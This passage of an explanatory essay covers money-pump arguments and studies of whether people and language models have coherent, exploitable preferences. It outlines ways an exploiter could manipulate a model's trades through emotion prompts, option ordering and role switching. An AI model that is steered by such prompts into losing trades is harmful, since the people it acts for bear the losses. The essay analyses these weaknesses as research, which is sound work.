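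If people learn only about the bets that cost them money, their other preferences may stay as they were. In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren tested whether the learning carries over by having participants make choices in two settings and exploiting their preference reversals in only one. Reversals fell in both settings, but participants mostly lowered their prices for the long shot and left their choices between bets unchanged. They seem to have learned to price bets better, which is narrower than learning to have coherent preferences.

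### Dealers and collectors

The economist John List studied experience gained in an ordinary market. In a 2003 study, he gave people at a sports card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item doesn't change how much people like it, about half should want to swap. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of the other participants. In a 2004 study, experienced card dealers were also more willing than other people to swap mugs and chocolate bars, so their experience seems to have carried over to goods they didn't deal in.

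The swaps were real, but List offered each person only one, so nobody could make money by leading them through a cycle of trades. Dealers may also have been less reluctant to swap before they had any experience, because people who hate parting with things are unlikely to become dealers. List addressed this in a 2011 field experiment by giving some participants extra trading experience, and he again found that experience reduced the reluctance to swap.

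This reluctance is a different failing from the one a money pump exploits. Someone who keeps the mug or the chocolate, whichever they are given, has inconsistent preferences unless ownership itself matters to them. But they refuse both swaps, so an exploiter can't take anything from them. Like Wentworth's committee with vetoes, they lose only the gains they would have made by trading. List's results show that people can learn to accept good trades by trading in markets, but give little evidence about whether they also learn to refuse bad ones.

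### From a possible loss to a change in preferences

In Chu and Chu's experiment, the experimenters had already found the participants' inconsistency and kept making offers, and the participants could change their answers. We can predict that incoherent agents will become coherent outside the laboratory only if we expect similar conditions there.

Repeated exploitation happens only if someone finds it worthwhile to make the offers. Suppose an exploiter earns $2 per loop of trades, the victim notices and stops trading after three loops, and it costs $10 to find a victim and work out their preferences. The exploiter would lose $4, so nobody would try. An agent that would learn quickly from being exploited may therefore never be exploited, and may keep its inconsistent preferences indefinitely.

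The loss also has to be large enough to justify the effort of changing. If circular preferences about ice cream lose you a penny a month, fixing them isn't worth an afternoon. Losses can still remove incoherent agents that don't learn, if agents that lose money go out of business. But this selection depends on an agent's total results, so a trader who picks shares very well can survive despite circular preferences about ice cream.

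Finally, the agent must be able to change after a loss. A person can remember the loss, but a language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, typically has fixed parameters once its developer releases it. Unless it has some record of earlier conversations, the same money pump can work on it again. Its developer could use the losses to train a new version, but only after noticing them.

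Even an agent that notices its loss might ask why it should change. Suppose it is always willing to buy or sell an apple for either $1 or $2. An exploiter sells it an apple for $2 and buys the apple back for $1. The agent is a dollar poorer, but it considered both trades fair, so by that reasoning it is as well off as when it started. It also prefers more money to less. The loss shows that these judgements conflict, but not which one the agent should revise. It could settle on one price for apples or stop caring about the dollar.

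People usually settle on a price, presumably because they are surer that they want the dollar than about what an apple is worth. That is a good reason for them, but it comes from how strongly they hold each preference, not from the conflict itself. An external reward can also resolve the conflict. If developers train an AI system to end up with as much money as possible, training will favour whichever change prevents the loss.

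In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined an argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Its premises are that these systems will avoid exploitation and that an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting this way. Bales concluded that the argument fails, though he thought the way it fails helps us see how to model such systems.

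A successful system presumably avoids large losses in the situations it actually meets, but it may still be exploitable in some other possible situation, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments require only that possibility. A system with gaps in its preferences could protect itself with a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's, though it may be under more pressure to fill the gaps if it often meets unexpected offers.

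Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Bales in arguing that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about what AI systems will do. They recommend studying how the systems work and which economic or evolutionary pressures act on them. This seems right, because the pressures on a system used for trading will differ from those on one used to answer homework questions.

### How consistent are language models' answers?

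Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

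They also used each model's choices to estimate its utility for every lottery, and compared that with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the question didn't state probabilities and the model had to judge, for example, how likely each candidate was to win an election. But when models could answer freely instead of picking from two options, even the largest named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

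Fitting a utility function to one set of answers is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same study and wrote better and worse versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, and a better version A+ to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. So as an outcome improves, the model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

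Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they identified the better step with an average accuracy of 97.3%, so the failures don't come from badly ordered ladders. The table gives the share of comparisons that passed for models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

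| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale and that reasoning improves it more than size does. The evidence for the benefit of reasoning comes mainly from the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning helped two of the other models only slightly, and GLM did worse with it. The effect of scale is also hard to test, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

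The test is also strict. If a model chooses A over B 95% of the time and A+ over B 90% of the time, the comparison fails, although the model clearly prefers both to B. An exploiter couldn't use that difference, because a money pump requires the model to switch sides, choosing A over B but B over A+. Ajayi and colleagues say that models usually committed firmly to one side, which suggests that some failures don't involve a switch, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish these from the failures that do.

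Reasoning also tended to help in other tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used questions written to test each of the four axioms, and found that models that reasoned before answering violated them less often. Other kinds of training may make models less coherent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) compared ten versions of Meta's Llama models and found mostly transitive choices. Violations occurred only in versions that Meta had trained further for conversation or following instructions.

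### A consistent questionnaire is not a defence

In these studies, the models answered separate questions and could not lose anything through their answers, so a model could do well and still be easy to exploit.

An exploiter needs to find only one cycle that it can turn into trades. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so if half a percent of those triples are circular, there are about 100,000 cycles to search.

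Combining a model's answers across different orders of the options can also hide a weakness. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which is a sensible way to measure what a model prefers on balance. But a model that always picks the first option would look indifferent between everything, because its combined answers would split evenly on every pair. An exploiter could get that model to accept any trade at any price by always listing the swap first.

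Order affects some models' answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices, which combined six levels of severity with two orders. In 36 of the 60 results, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but no model's choices did so on all 12 sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between being coherent about economic content and ignoring features that make no economic difference. Models can behave "like textbook rational agents" on the first and still fail at the second, and an exploiter could take advantage of that failure.

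A prompt can also change a model's willingness to take risks. When Tak and colleagues told a small model called Qwen3 to act afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled even when the sure payment was larger than the gamble's average payout. Suppose such a model holds $10. An exploiter who can prompt it tells it to act angry and trades it a ticket with an even chance of paying $18 for the $10, then tells it to act afraid and buys the ticket back for $5. The model has lost half its money without the gamble being played, though Gustafsson's argument wouldn't count this against it because he assumes fixed preferences.

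A model can also look exploitable when it isn't. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, in every combination of model and data it tested, the inconsistencies were too large to be explained by one ranking plus random noise. Suppose that in each conversation a model follows one of three equally likely rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Across many conversations, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often.

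An exploiter can pump this model if it picks a new ranking for every offer. By repeating refused offers, the exploiter can lead it round the loop in four and a half offers on average. Nobody can pump the model within a single conversation if it picks a ranking at the start and keeps to it. The model's answers to separate questions look the same in both cases.

### Profits on paper and actual trades

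We can measure the incoherence of probabilities as a sum of money, even if nobody trades. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall within various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. They computed the largest profit that somebody could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. Somebody who bets on each range separately, and against the two combined, makes 0.0334 per unit of each bet whatever happens. Over the three bets, this is a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

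The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, though coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Irrelevant details in the question could raise incoherence tenfold, and more logical connections between questions could raise it by smaller amounts.

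*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how much such a system would lose by trading. An exploiter who makes 0.2% of the stake may not cover the cost of finding the bets.

Andrews and Sarkar stress that the profits they report measure incoherence and are not financial returns, since nobody could place these bets. Few tests take a model through a real sequence of trades. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' answers. A money pump in a model's answers shows that its stated preferences are exploitable. To learn whether the model would accept the trades, an experimenter would have to give it a balance, make the offers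 within one conversation, and see whether it detected that it was buying back what it had sold. Repeating the test with different goods, as Cherry and colleagues did with people, would show whether any learning carried over.

### Coherence without an exploiter

Developers could train their models to be more coherent before anyone exploits them. Andrews proposes giving a model large numbers of invented choices and penalizing it in training according to how far its answers are from coherent. For probabilities, the penalty is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. For spending decisions, it is based on how much the model's budgets must shrink before its choices stop contradicting each other.

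In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on this last measure when Chen and colleagues, whose work Andrews describes, gave it budgets to divide between two goods. It did better than human participants in similar experiments. But Andrews points out that contradictions are easier to miss with only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

This kind of training would push models towards coherence, which ordinary trade may not do. But the models would become coherent because their developers wanted them to, so the training's success wouldn't confirm that exploitation drives agents towards expected utility. The training also wouldn't determine the models' goals, since a model with terrible goals can satisfy every axiom.

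Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That is reasonable for measurement, but it doesn't protect the model from an exploiter, who could ask it to play one role when it buys and another when it sells. Another study he cites found that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its spending choices much less consistent.
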